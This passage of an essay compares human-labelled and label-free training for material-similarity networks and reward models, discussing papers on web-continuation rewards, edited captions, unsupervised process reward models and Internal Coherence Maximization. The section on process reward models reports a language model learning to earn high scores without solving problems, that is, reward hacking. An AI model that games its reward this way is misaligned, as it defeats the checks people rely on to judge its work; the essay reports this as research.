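2. The labels are what separates that model from the earlier measures.
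3. Therefore the model needed the labels.

Lagunas and colleagues nearly drew this conclusion about materials. After comparing their network with six formulas, they wrote that a BRDF-based metric "would be unable to predict human similarity judgements". A year later, a network trained to imitate a BRDF formula predicted those judgements almost as well as their network had. Their evidence for the first step was sound, since their network beat every formula by a wide margin, but the other two steps are where the argument has problems.

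### What else differed

The network of Lagunas and colleagues had human answers, ImageNet features and 39,000 training pictures, while the six formulas had none of these. Before Delanoy and colleagues ran the experiment that separates the effect of the human answers from that of the deep features, they wrote that the network's success was "presumably" due to both.

Published reward models for language are just as hard to compare. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading ones, all built on either Llama or Gemma, Google's family of open models. Each reward model scored every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variation in how the ten ranked the tokens. One developer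 had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". If two reward models differ in both base and labels, nobody can tell from their scores how much the labels contributed.

The repair is to hold everything fixed except the source of the labels. Mehta and Bonner (2026) used a strict control of this kind in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained networks from random weights on the same ImageNet pictures, with the same architecture and settings, and changed only the classes that the networks had to learn. To make the classes without annotators, they found the directions along which the features of a pretrained network such as CLIP vary most. Splitting the pictures at the median along one direction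 gives two classes, using two directions gives four, and using three gives eight, so each label conveys at most three bits of information about a picture.

They compared each network's distances between 1,854 kinds of object with distances fitted to 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched the human distances better than an identical network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the advantage held for 82% of the objects. The eight-class network also did better than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Training on coarse classes with about 1% of the pictures beat training on the 1,000 categories with all of them.

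This result makes it more plausible that a different training task without similarity judgements could have produced some of the gains that Fu and colleagues and Muttenthaler and colleagues got from human labels. Mehta and Bonner don't show that such a task would have matched the tuned networks, because their comparison includes no network trained on human similarity judgements. They also measured plain distances, which understate what CLIP's features contain.

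Even a perfect control could not prove that human labels are necessary. It can show that they raised a score above what one particular substitute achieved, but necessity is a claim about every possible substitute. In 2019 the only network of this kind trained without human answers agreed with the majority 58% of the time. The next substitute tried reached 80%, so the first result could not have shown that networks need people to learn material similarity.

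### The argument against labels

The opposite argument is that human labels are unnecessary because a network trained on a proxy scores about the same as its human-trained counterpart. This argument needs three more premises: that the test covers what matters, that the proxy carries no human judgement, and that a comparable proxy exists for whatever one wants to predict.

Lagunas and colleagues' own experiments give a reason to doubt that agreement covers what matters. Besides agreement, they report perplexity, which takes account of how confident a model is:

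perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gives 50% has a perplexity of 2. Their final network agreed with 80.7% of the majority's choices and had a perplexity of 1.55, which corresponds to a typical probability of 65% for the right answer. The version trained with only the probability-based term of the loss agreed slightly more often, at 82.3%, but its perplexity was 2.13. That is worse than a coin toss, so the second network must have been very confident in many of its errors.

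These two networks differ in agreement by about as much as the human-trained and BRDF-trained networks do, and the one with higher agreement has worse perplexity and reproduces the distances between materials less accurately. Delanoy and colleagues report no perplexity for either of their networks. They found that the BRDF-trained network fails to separate metals from non-metals, but they leave open on their poster how different its feature space is from human perception.

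Such a difference could matter more in use than in a triplet test. Lagunas and colleagues used their network for gamut mapping, which means finding the closest look a printer can produce when it cannot reproduce the original. A program searches over mixtures of inks and keeps the one whose picture the network places closest to the original. The search will exploit any systematic error in the network's distances, even one that rarely affects a random triplet. If the network places very glossy plastics beside very glossy metals, the search might choose a print that looks like plastic when the original looks like steel. Delanoy and colleagues did not test their network on this task, so the equal scores do not show whether the difference matters there.

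### How people chose the cube root

The error in the claim that the proxy carries no human judgement is easier to trace. Graphics software often replaces a measured material with a compact mathematical model, setting the model's parameters by minimising an error formula. In *Toward a Perceptually Based Metric for BRDF Modeling*, Fores, Ferwerda and Gu (2012) fitted several such models to measured materials using different error formulas, then asked people to compare how faithful the results looked. The cube-root formula produced better visual matches than other formulas based on the root-mean-square difference for every model they fitted. Its advantage shrank as the materials' highlights went from sharp to broad.

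People had to settle this because physics does not determine how much a difference in the highlight should count relative to a difference elsewhere. Suppose a reference material reflects 1,000 units at its highlight and 0.1 away from it. Candidate A reflects 900 and 0.1, and candidate B reflects 1,000 and 0.9. On the raw values, A differs from the reference by 100 and B by 0.8, so B is much closer. After taking the cube root of each value, A differs by 0.35 and B by 0.50, so A is closer. With the same measurements, the exponent determines which material a network will learn to treat as more similar.

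Later studies supported the choice, though not always strongly. *Perceived quality of BRDF models* (Kavoosighafi, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lavoué and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that a cube root improves this kind of fitting. In the 2019 test by Lagunas and colleagues, the cube-root formula agreed with the majority 2.7 points more often than the plain root-mean-square difference. Delanoy and colleagues then trained their network on the cube-root formula and evaluated it against answers from the same 2019 collection. People had therefore helped to select the proxy twice before the "objective" network was tested, and the second time their judgements came from the same collection as the test answers.

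A research group that started from Kavoosighafi and colleagues' experiment would probably have picked a different proxy from the cube root. Twenty people viewed a rotating model of a rabbit on a stereoscopic display and chose which of two approximations looked closer to the original material. The cube-root formula's errors had a correlation of 0.40 with perceived quality, hardly better than the 0.38 for the plain difference. The best BRDF formula, which uses a logarithm, reached 0.55, and a simple measure of colour difference between the rendered pictures reached 0.85. But the experiment tested small errors in copies of one material, while the triplets compare different materials, so these figures don't show that the cube root was a poor choice for Delanoy and colleagues.

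Picking one of three formulas conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of human judgement, while each of the 114,840 answers in the 2019 study could convey up to one bit. This is a good argument for the proxy, since a few bits of human guidance replaced a large collection of labels. But the 1.6 bits leave out the human knowledge that went into inventing the candidate formulas, and a choice that conveys few bits can still have a large effect. Training a third network on the plain root-mean-square difference would measure that effect. If this network also reached about 80%, human selection of the formula would have contributed almost nothing, but if it reached only 70%, much of the near tie would be due to the people who took part in the earlier studies.

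### Human judgement without preference labels

The choice of a proxy is one of several ways human judgement can influence a model that has never trained on preference labels.

**Pretraining.** People wrote the text that language models learn from, and they named the objects in ImageNet. A program produced the eight classes in Mehta and Bonner's study, but it used the features of CLIP, which had learned from captions. The source of the classes mattered, because when Mehta and Bonner derived classes from raw pixels instead, the trained networks matched activity in the higher visual areas of human and monkey brains less well than an untrained network did. Deliberately putting human judgement into pretraining does not always make networks agree more with people. EcoSet, an alternative to ImageNet, was designed partly to bring networks closer to human perception, yet Muttenthaler and colleagues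 found that networks trained on it agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet.

Mehta and Bonner also built eight classes by combining three distinctions that neuroscientists consider important in vision: natural or artificial, large or small, and indoors or outdoors. A language model assigned each ImageNet category to one of the eight, and people then checked the assignments. A network trained on these classes also matched human similarity judgements better than 1,000-class training did, though not as well as the network trained on CLIP-derived classes. No one compared two pictures to produce the labels, but people did choose the distinctions they were based on.

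A researcher who measures distances in a network must choose which of its many layers to use. Mehta and Bonner chose the layer using human judgements of 370 kinds of object and reported results on the other 1,484. This separation prevents them from overstating the score, but the chosen layer still depends on human answers. Choosing the constants in a formula raises the same issue. One of the logarithmic formulas that Kavoosighafi and colleagues tested includes a small number that stops measurement noise from dominating the result. The formula's correlation with human judgements was 0.30 when that number was 0.1 and 0.51 when it was 0.0001, and without those judgements they could not have known which value to prefer.

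Someone has to define the task by deciding what the model should predict. Lagunas and colleagues asked participants which candidate had "a more similar appearance" to the reference, and opened each batch with practice comparisons whose answers the researchers had judged obvious. A developer who prompts a language model to prefer honest, concise replies makes a similar decision.

A computer can generate millions of comparisons by imitating a smaller set of human ones. *AligNet*, a training set for vision networks, comes from a teacher model fitted to human odd-one-out choices. Networks trained on it never use a human choice directly, but they still depend on the human labels used to fit the teacher.

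**The test.** Researchers who choose among several networks, losses or proxies by how well each agrees with people are using the test judgements as training data, if only a little. Lagunas and colleagues compared losses and architectures by that measure, among others, before choosing a final version.

If "without human labels" meant without any of these, it would describe hardly any model in use. The narrower question about preference labels is still worth asking because a developer has to pay for new comparisons whenever the task changes, whereas a pretrained network already exists and a formula needs choosing only once.

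### Four meanings of "needed"

Some of the disagreement about human labels comes from a shift in what people mean by needing them. The table separates four meanings.

| Labels are needed for | What would show that they are not | Material similarity so far |
|---|---|---|
| this score on these data | the same network, trained on other labels, scores as high | a two-point gap, close to the test's margin of error |
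| any method to reach the score | a single success without labels, by any design | done for 80%, open for 82% |
| good behaviour in use | equal results on the actual task | untested |
| knowing that the model works | a trustworthy check that involves no human judgement | no such check |

Each row requires quite different evidence. One success refutes the claim that no method can reach a score without labels, but no number of failures can prove it. Delanoy and colleagues state on their poster that the structure of deep networks can model material similarity "even without training with human data". Their experiment supports this well as a claim about what is possible. It would not show whether a company should ship the BRDF-trained network in a design program, where customers might notice if it occasionally confused steel with plastic.

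Even when a model can reach a given score without human labels, developers may also need labels to measure that score. Delanoy and colleagues' classification network met its training goal by learning to tell apart every material in the database, but only a comparison with human answers showed that it agreed with people 59% of the time. A developer with both networks but no test judgements would have had only the earlier human studies of the formula as evidence that the BRDF-trained network was better at predicting people's answers.

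Test judgements have one economic advantage over training labels, because many models can share them. Researchers used the answers collected for the 2019 study to evaluate the BRDF-trained network in 2020 and several more measures in Ye's replication. The saving shrinks as researchers start choosing designs by their score on the same answers, because the test gradually becomes part of the training.

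### Helpfulness has no instrument

Even if the proxy worked perfectly for material similarity, that would not show that a comparable proxy exists for preferences between replies. A gonioreflectometer measures how a surface reflects light. That measurement is closely tied to the human judgement because people see the reflected light when they compare two materials. The formula may weigh the differences badly, but it starts from the physical cause of the judgement it is supposed to predict.

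No instrument measures how helpful a reply is. Programs can check some of the qualities that contribute to helpfulness, such as whether a calculation is correct or whether code runs. These checks cover only part of what the person wants, and they sometimes favor a less helpful reply. If someone working on a chess puzzle asks for a hint, a chess program can verify that a full solution is correct, but giving that solution spoils the puzzle. The check misses the person's purpose, which the text of the reply does not contain. A developer could come closer to measuring helpfulness by recording whether users solved their problem, but someone must still define what counts as solved, and the measurement requires people to use the system.

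A scale for replies also lacks the fixed point that zero distance gives a similarity metric. Suppose an unsupervised method finds a direction in a language model's features that orders replies exactly as a good reward model would, but it is unclear which end is better. If treating one end as better gives 80% agreement with people, treating the other as better gives 20%. Choosing the useful scorer over the harmful one takes a single bit of human judgement, which a handful of labelled pairs could supply. Preferences can therefore require human labels without requiring many.

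The BRDF formula used one exponent to balance highlights against the rest of the surface for all materials. Balancing the qualities of a reply takes somewhat more, because a reply can be correct, brief, kind and cautious to different degrees, and even perfect measurements of those four qualities would leave three relative weights to set. The weights also vary with the request, since brevity matters more in a recipe than in a eulogy. If pretrained features already represent the qualities, human labels are needed mainly to set these weights, as they were for the frozen networks that judged damaged photographs.

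Defenders of human labels can point out that the material result is unusual, since gloss alone seems to predict most of people's answers and the formula happens to track gloss. Training on human answers has made a large difference where judgements draw on more than one property. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the paper that introduced AligNet, reports odd-one-out accuracies of 35% to 57% for a set of vision networks in the setting where its training helped most. The worst network was barely above chance (33%). After training, all the networks scored between 66% and 69%, and the one that had been worst became the best. An opponent would have to name a proxy that does the same and, for preferences between replies, explain what it measures.

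The same paper, however, also contains evidence for the other side. Ordinary classifiers and image-and-text networks were already close to the noise ceiling on triplets where two of the three pictures belonged to one class and the odd one to another. Labels were nearly redundant for these comparisons but valuable for others, so a benchmark's average depends on how many of each it contains.

Opponents of human labels have a better reply than the material result alone. Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text in which people praise, criticise, correct and thank one another, so the missing instrument may already be in the features, though it never was for reflectance. Christian and colleagues found traces of this when they compared Llama and Gemma before any reward training. Even the versions that had only learned to continue text showed the same contrast as the finished reward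 models. When asked about the greatest thing ever, Llama gave relatively higher probability to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". Pretraining had evidently supplied something that functions like a set of values before any preference labels were used.

But pretraining supplied different values to different models, and human text alone does not settle which of them a reward model should have. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. When they added reward models based on Qwen, a third family, even 100,000 pairs did not bring those into line with the other two. At least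 for these values, the preference labels supplied something that pretraining had not.

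## Reward models trained without human preference labels

No instrument measures helpfulness, so training a reward model without human choices requires another source of comparisons. Some researchers use the order of text on a web page or plant errors in correct descriptions. Others use the judgement of a language model, either the one being trained or another. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that these signals may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created. Only a few of the experiments include an otherwise identical model trained on human labels.

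### The real continuation of a web page

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages from existing web pages about mathematics into a beginning and a continuation. They trained a reward model to score each beginning higher with its own continuation than with one from another passage in the same batch. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the real continuation in place of the reply a person chose. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, because each beginning has 31 wrong continuations.

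Fan and colleagues added a penalty on the squared scores to stop them from drifting or growing very large. After training on 11 million tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained an average of 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It gained 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, although the training text was not about safety.

The gain depended heavily on how hard the wrong continuations were to reject. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only between sentences, the gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that this rule discarded many passages and left batches of unrelated texts. A model can reject a paragraph on triangles as the continuation of a question about interest rates without understanding either. When the cuts could fall anywhere, a batch often contained neighbouring pieces of the same page, which took closer reading to tell apart.

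These gains are measured against a low baseline, the same network with a randomly initialised scoring head. They also use the highest score at any point in training, which can't be identified without the benchmark's labels. Even the best of the four networks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached only 73.8% on the original RewardBench, far below the best reward models. That put it 18th among models of its size, although it ranked fifth on RewardBench 2.

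Fan and colleagues report that their reward models match or beat, on mathematics problems, two models of similar size from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a family trained on curated preference data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because some of the models have different underlying networks.

The signal measures whether a text follows from what came before it. That should help with mathematics, since a wrong solution contains a step that doesn't follow. It seems less suited to preferences about tone or usefulness, because an unhelpful reply can be a natural continuation of a conversation.

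### A caption and its edited copy

Li and colleagues made their own wrong answers by editing 70,000 web captions with a simple program, usually changing a single fact. Other edits shuffled a caption's sentences or attached the end of another caption, and a few replaced the whole caption with one from a different image. The program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

A linear probe on the frozen Qwen3-VL network then computes the reward:

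r(x, q, y) = w · (1/|y|) Σₜ hₜ

Here x is the image, q is the prompt, and y is the response, which is |y| tokens long. The vector hₜ is the network's state at token t in one chosen layer, and w contains the probe's weights, of which the smallest version has 2,048. For each group of eight pairs, the loss compares each of the eight original captions with each of the eight edited ones, for a total of 64 comparisons.

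A language model would more usually write the rejected captions, but its captions would differ from the originals in length and style as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues tried this by training a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, a collection of paired responses about images, where chance is 50%. Swapping whole captions between images also failed. Recognising a swapped caption takes only a rough idea of the picture's topic, and a network fine-tuned on those pairs alone reached 99% accuracy at this task but did slightly worse on the benchmark than the untrained network.

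Li and colleagues also derive what this kind of training rewards. With wholly unrestricted scores, and leaving aside the comparisons between a caption and its own edited copy, the best possible score is

s(y) = (1/β) log(p(y) / q(y)) + constant

where p(y) is the probability of the response among original captions for that image and prompt, q(y) is its probability among the rejected ones, and β is a constant that they set at 0.1. If one response is twice as probable among the originals as among the rejected captions, and another is equally probable in both, the first scores about 7 points higher. The score thus measures how little a response resembles an edited caption. A linear head can only approximate this ratio, but the formula gives the proxy a definite meaning, which is more than one can say for most rewards.

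In the 4-billion-parameter network, reading the layer six below the top instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the five benchmark categories that Li and colleagues use to compare heads. They chose the layer by its score on Multimodal RewardBench, which has human labels, so they treat that benchmark as development data. Choosing one of 36 layers conveys at most about five bits of human judgement, and several neighbouring layers did almost as well. Still, the gain was larger than the 3.5-point difference between training the same network on edited captions and training it on curated preference pairs.

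The table shows agreement in percent. The untrained network judges a response by how probable it is as text.

| Test | 4B network, untrained | 4B with probe | 32B with probe | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 52.5 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| VL-RewardBench, false descriptions | 52.2 | 77.4 | 81.0 | |
| VL-RewardBench, general requests | 46.4 | 42.0 | 47.5 | |
| Multimodal RewardBench, correctness | 44.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 62.6 |
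| Multimodal RewardBench, preference | 55.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |

The largest probe beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. But 749 of that benchmark's 1,247 pairs test for false descriptions of an image, which are the errors Li and colleagues planted. On the 181 general requests, the probe does no better than chance. Similarly, on Multimodal RewardBench, the probe added 26 points to the 4B network's score on correctness but only 6 on preference. The 32B network with its probe added another 1.5 points on preference, and still trailed GPT-4o by 5.4. Planted errors seem to be a good substitute for human labels where people care about accuracy, but a much weaker one for other preferences.

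The method can also leave an important preference undetermined. On the benchmark's safety and bias pairs, the 2B probe scored 99.8% and the 8B probe 18.7%, although they were trained in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues attribute this to response length. The 2B probe tended to give longer responses lower scores, while the 8B probe tended to give them higher scores, because nothing in the training loss requires the head to ignore length.

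The probe's training pairs have no human preference labels, but its backbone may have been trained on preference data. Qwen3-VL is an instruction-tuned network, and developers often use such data at that stage. The 32B network also scored higher without the probe on MMRB2, a benchmark that includes generated images. It averaged 64.6% when Li and colleagues prompted it to compare two responses directly, while the probe averaged 59.9%. The probe uses less compute, however, because it doesn't have to generate a written judgement.

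Their matched comparison used 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of preferences supplied by AI models. With the 2B network frozen, training on edited captions gave 57% to 58% on the five categories, and training on RLAIF-V gave 54%. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the RLAIF-V pairs, it reached 61%, so the frozen head had missed some of the useful information in those pairs. The head trained on captions also had more than twice as much text, because the captions were longer. No version of this experiment used human choices, so it compares only two substitutes for human labels.

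### The first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole reply. To train one, people with a mathematical background usually have to mark where each solution first goes wrong, which is slow. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the first error instead.

They insert a plus sign after each step before the supposed error and a minus sign after the erroneous step. A language model then gives the probability of each sign. The score for an error at step j is

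S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over the steps t before j

If a solution has three steps and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first error is most likely at step three, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The probability is 0.10 for step one, 0.18 for step two and 0.22 for no error.

Judging solutions one at a time in this way is unreliable, so Gadetsky and colleagues put several marked solutions into one prompt, where the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They train a copy of the model to propose error positions that score well together, and the finished reward model can evaluate solutions one by one. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, this method raised the F1 score (a combined measure of success on correct and faulty solutions) from 26.6 to 39.8 on the Omni-MATH problems,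 which are among the hardest. It raised F1 by 8 to 14 points on the other three sets.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained two reward models using the same network and the same solutions, one with the dataset's step labels and one without. They then used each model to choose the best of eight answers to each problem in three mathematics collections. The chosen answers were correct 60.1% of the time without labels and 60.0% with them.

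The tie is less impressive because the test did not separate good reward models from bad ones. All ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although different groups trained them with different kinds of labels. A perfect chooser would have scored 69.1%, so all ten had room to improve. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their model may trail the best supervised ones at locating errors, which tests more directly what it learned.

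The supervised and unsupervised reward models differed more clearly when the researchers used them to train language models. With the supervised reward model, training collapsed within 50 iterations on one 7-billion-parameter network because the network learned to earn high scores without solving the problems. The same network completed its training with the unsupervised reward model. A third network eventually exploited both reward models, and the researchers have not fully explained the difference. Still, the difference counts against the assumption that correct labels always produce a safer reward. These results concern whether a step is correct, however, and people can agree on that far more readily than on which of two poems or apologies is better.

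### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, applied a similar idea to preferences. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled pairs of replies, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, and trains the model on those labels.

Each example is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which the method labels true or false. To measure mutual predictability, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms. A second term subtracts contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A:

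U = α × Σ log P(label | its example and all other labelled examples) − contradictions

The weight α starts at 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and the reverse of each. Four labellings avoid contradictions. Two of them pair honesty with test-hacking or lying with correct code, and in those neither label helps predict the other. The other two are the sensible labelling and its exact opposite. Both are coherent, but a model that has learned from text how people use the word "harmless" gives the sensible one a higher probability.

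The task description thus determines which end of the scale counts as better, which otherwise requires at least one bit of human labelling. An older method called CCS searches for a direction in a network's features that gives logically consistent answers, but it does not determine which end of that direction means true, so Wen and colleagues report whichever end scores higher.

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM uses a search:

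1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, preferably one that could contradict an existing label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in the light of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T declines during the search.

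At the initial temperature of 10, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted. After 2,000 rounds, the temperature has fallen to about 1.2 and the chance to about 1%. The search can therefore undo early mistakes, but later it accepts little except improvements. Wen and colleagues found that the search needed two to four rounds per example.

The contradiction check was essential for preferences. Without it, the search nearly always gave every pair the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict. Gadetsky and colleagues had to correct for the same failure, because their joint score could become very high when every solution had its error at the same position.

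### The same replies with different labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on mathematical solutions, claims about common misconceptions, and assistant replies to requests from the Alpaca dataset. They used Llama models that had only been trained to continue text, so no earlier preference training could have helped. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the training labels | Mathematical solutions | Misconceptions | Alpaca replies |
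|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | |
| One human choice per pair | | | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

In the Alpaca column, the network and task stay the same and only the source of the labels changes. ICM did best, beating human labels by 2.5 points. Asking the pretrained model directly which reply was better gave about 50%, so its features, like CLIP's, contained far more information than this method extracted.

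It is less clear how much the 2.5-point gap means. The test has 933 pairs, so the gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Wen and colleagues report a spread of less than one point over three runs, but repeated training does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test. If both models answered the same pairs, the gap would reach two standard errors only if they disagreed on fewer than about 15% of them. A cautious reading is that ICM did about as well as human labels, and perhaps somewhat better.

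The human training labels also came from only one person for each of the 2,048 pairs, while each test label was the majority choice of four people. Training on majority choices might have closed the gap. The experiment supports the claim that a pretrained model's own labels can replace about 2,000 single-person labels for training, though it still relied on human labels for testing.

To test whether accuracy alone explained ICM's results, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models that used the corrupted labels always did substantially worse than models that used ICM's. ICM's errors apparently fit how the model already represents the task, and so interfere less with learning than random errors do. For the same reason, ICM can bring out only salient concepts, meaning those that the pretrained model already represents strongly and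 readily uses to sort examples. It failed completely on an arbitrary preference about poems that the researchers invented.

The next experiment used Anthropic's models and production-quality human labels. It compared reward models trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of replies with reward models trained on human labels for the same pairs. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weaker model, ICM's labels did slightly better than human labels on RewardBench. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM's labels reached 79%, but human labels did better on average. On two difficult parts of the test, hard chat comparisons and mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%.

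This is the clearest evidence here for the value of human labels, because it holds both the network and the replies fixed. Only the stronger model, Sonnet, gained from the labels on average, whereas a stronger pretrained model should need them less if pretraining makes them redundant. Perhaps Sonnet could learn distinctions from the labels that Haiku could not. Wen and colleagues predict that the advantage of human labels will disappear once models are better than people at the tasks in question.

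The number of labels also matters. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Unlabelled pairs cost almost nothing, so a developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels may do better with the model's own labels.

The last experiment trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with each kind of reward model, for 250,000 episodes. They scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Its chat scores also rose about 2.5 times as fast during training. Wen and colleagues suspect that the production labels were better for mathematics and code, where a careful annotator can establish the right answer.

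A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants, and no people rated them for this comparison. The scorer was probably trained on human preferences itself. If so, the result shows that the assistant trained with ICM scores as well as the other one under a human-trained reward model. That is useful to a company that trusts the scorer, but it doesn't show which assistant users would prefer. The chat results give some reason for caution, because the human-labelled reward model was more accurate on hard chat comparisons, yet the assistant trained on it got lower chat scores.

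The researchers still set the standard by telling the model to look for the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" output. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant, but say that people would have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

### Borrowed preferences

In AI feedback, a developer asks a fully trained assistant which of two replies is better and trains a reward model on its answers. This is common and cheaper than hiring annotators. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used preference datasets from 2023. These labels involve no new human choices, but the assistant that provides such labels has usually been trained on many earlier ones. Wen and colleagues cite the chat versions of Llama 2, whose developers used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human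 preference judgements.

A reward model trained on AI feedback therefore depends indirectly on human choices, like the vision networks trained on AligNet. Its success shows that a developer can reuse human preferences for new prompts, but it is not evidence that a model could have worked without them.

The reuse worked well on Alpaca. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 65.2%, no better than the 65.5% from new human labels, even though the researchers took the majority of ten GPT-4o answers for each pair. Wen and colleagues think the human data in GPT-4o's training may limit its judgement of helpfulness. That would explain why ICM, which used a pretrained model without such training, scored higher, but the small test makes it hard to confirm.

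Wang and colleagues make a related argument against AI feedback. A dataset cannot easily be more accurate than its labeller, and GPT-4 agrees with RewardBench's labels only 86.0% of the time, well behind the best reward models trained on human choices. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to imitate it, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference.

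### What specialist annotators add

*WildReward* (2026) tries to get human feedback without hiring annotators. As its subtitle indicates, it learns reward models from users' interactions with chatbots. Wang and colleagues instead paid for expertise when they built HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. Annotators gave a short reason for each choice and were not allowed to use language models.

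The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on parts of this dataset and on three earlier ones. The table shows the scores, in percent, on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two tests designed to be harder than RewardBench.

| Training data | Source of labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | people | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | people | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | people | 78.5 | 68.9 |
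| HelpSteer2-Preference | people | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | people and AI | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | people and AI | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The datasets with only human labels score highest on both tests, which favours careful annotation. But the prompts, replies and number of pairs also differ between datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The margins also depend on which part of HelpSteer3 is used. All 40,476 samples beat the 9,125 of HelpSteer2 by only 1.2 points on one test and 0.3 on the other, while the 8,063 multilingual samples alone did better than the full set. The highest scores come from choosing the best subset for each test.

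The chat questions in RM-Bench pair a reply from GPT-4o with a copy that contains a planted error, sometimes a single wrong word. JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the correct reply. High scores on these benchmarks show that human preference labels can teach a reward model to spot mistakes, but planted errors teach the same skill without annotators. An obvious next step would be to train the same Llama network on planted errors. The benchmarks are a weaker test of the qualities that Wang and colleagues give as the reason for using people, such as whether a story is engaging.

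In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues similarly complain that the best open reward models do poorly on most benchmarks and miss the subtler parts of human preference. They respond by having people and AI curate the preference data together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses more human input than a choice between two replies, because the choice does not include the reason for it, and a reward model can pick the right reply for the wrong reason. The paper therefore trains a model to write critiques that resemble human ones. Good human critiques are expensive, and the paper concedes that they may be unnecessary.

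The code portion of HelpSteer3 shows most clearly what annotators contribute. A reward model trained only on that portion judged code less accurately than one trained only on the science questions, scoring 65.5% against 68.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% against 66.7% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues had asked the annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only whether the code works. Across all of RM-Bench, the model trained on code was right 94.0% of the time when the correct reply was longer or more heavily formatted, and 52.2% of the time when the wrong reply was longer or more heavily formatted.

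Part of that is a bias, since length isn't valuable in itself. But a programmer who has to maintain the code has good reasons to want comments. Comments don't change test results, so a reward model that learned only from those results would have had no training signal favoring the version with comments.

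## Models that agree with people equally often and reward different things

The human-trained and BRDF-trained material networks matched people's choices 82% and 80% of the time. These figures don't measure how often the networks matched each other.

With two options, the networks give different answers to a triplet exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let x be the share of triplets that both get wrong. The human-trained network is wrong on 18%, so it alone is wrong on 0.18 − x, and the BRDF-trained network alone is wrong on 0.20 − x. The share on which they disagree is therefore

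D = (0.18 − x) + (0.20 − x) = 0.38 − 2x

The overlap x must be between zero and 0.18, the smaller error rate, so D lies between 2% and 38%, or 60 to 1,140 disagreements on 3,000 triplets. If the errors were independent, x would be 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036 and D would be 30.8%, or 924 disagreements. The true number is probably lower, because triplets that divide people tend to be hard for both networks.

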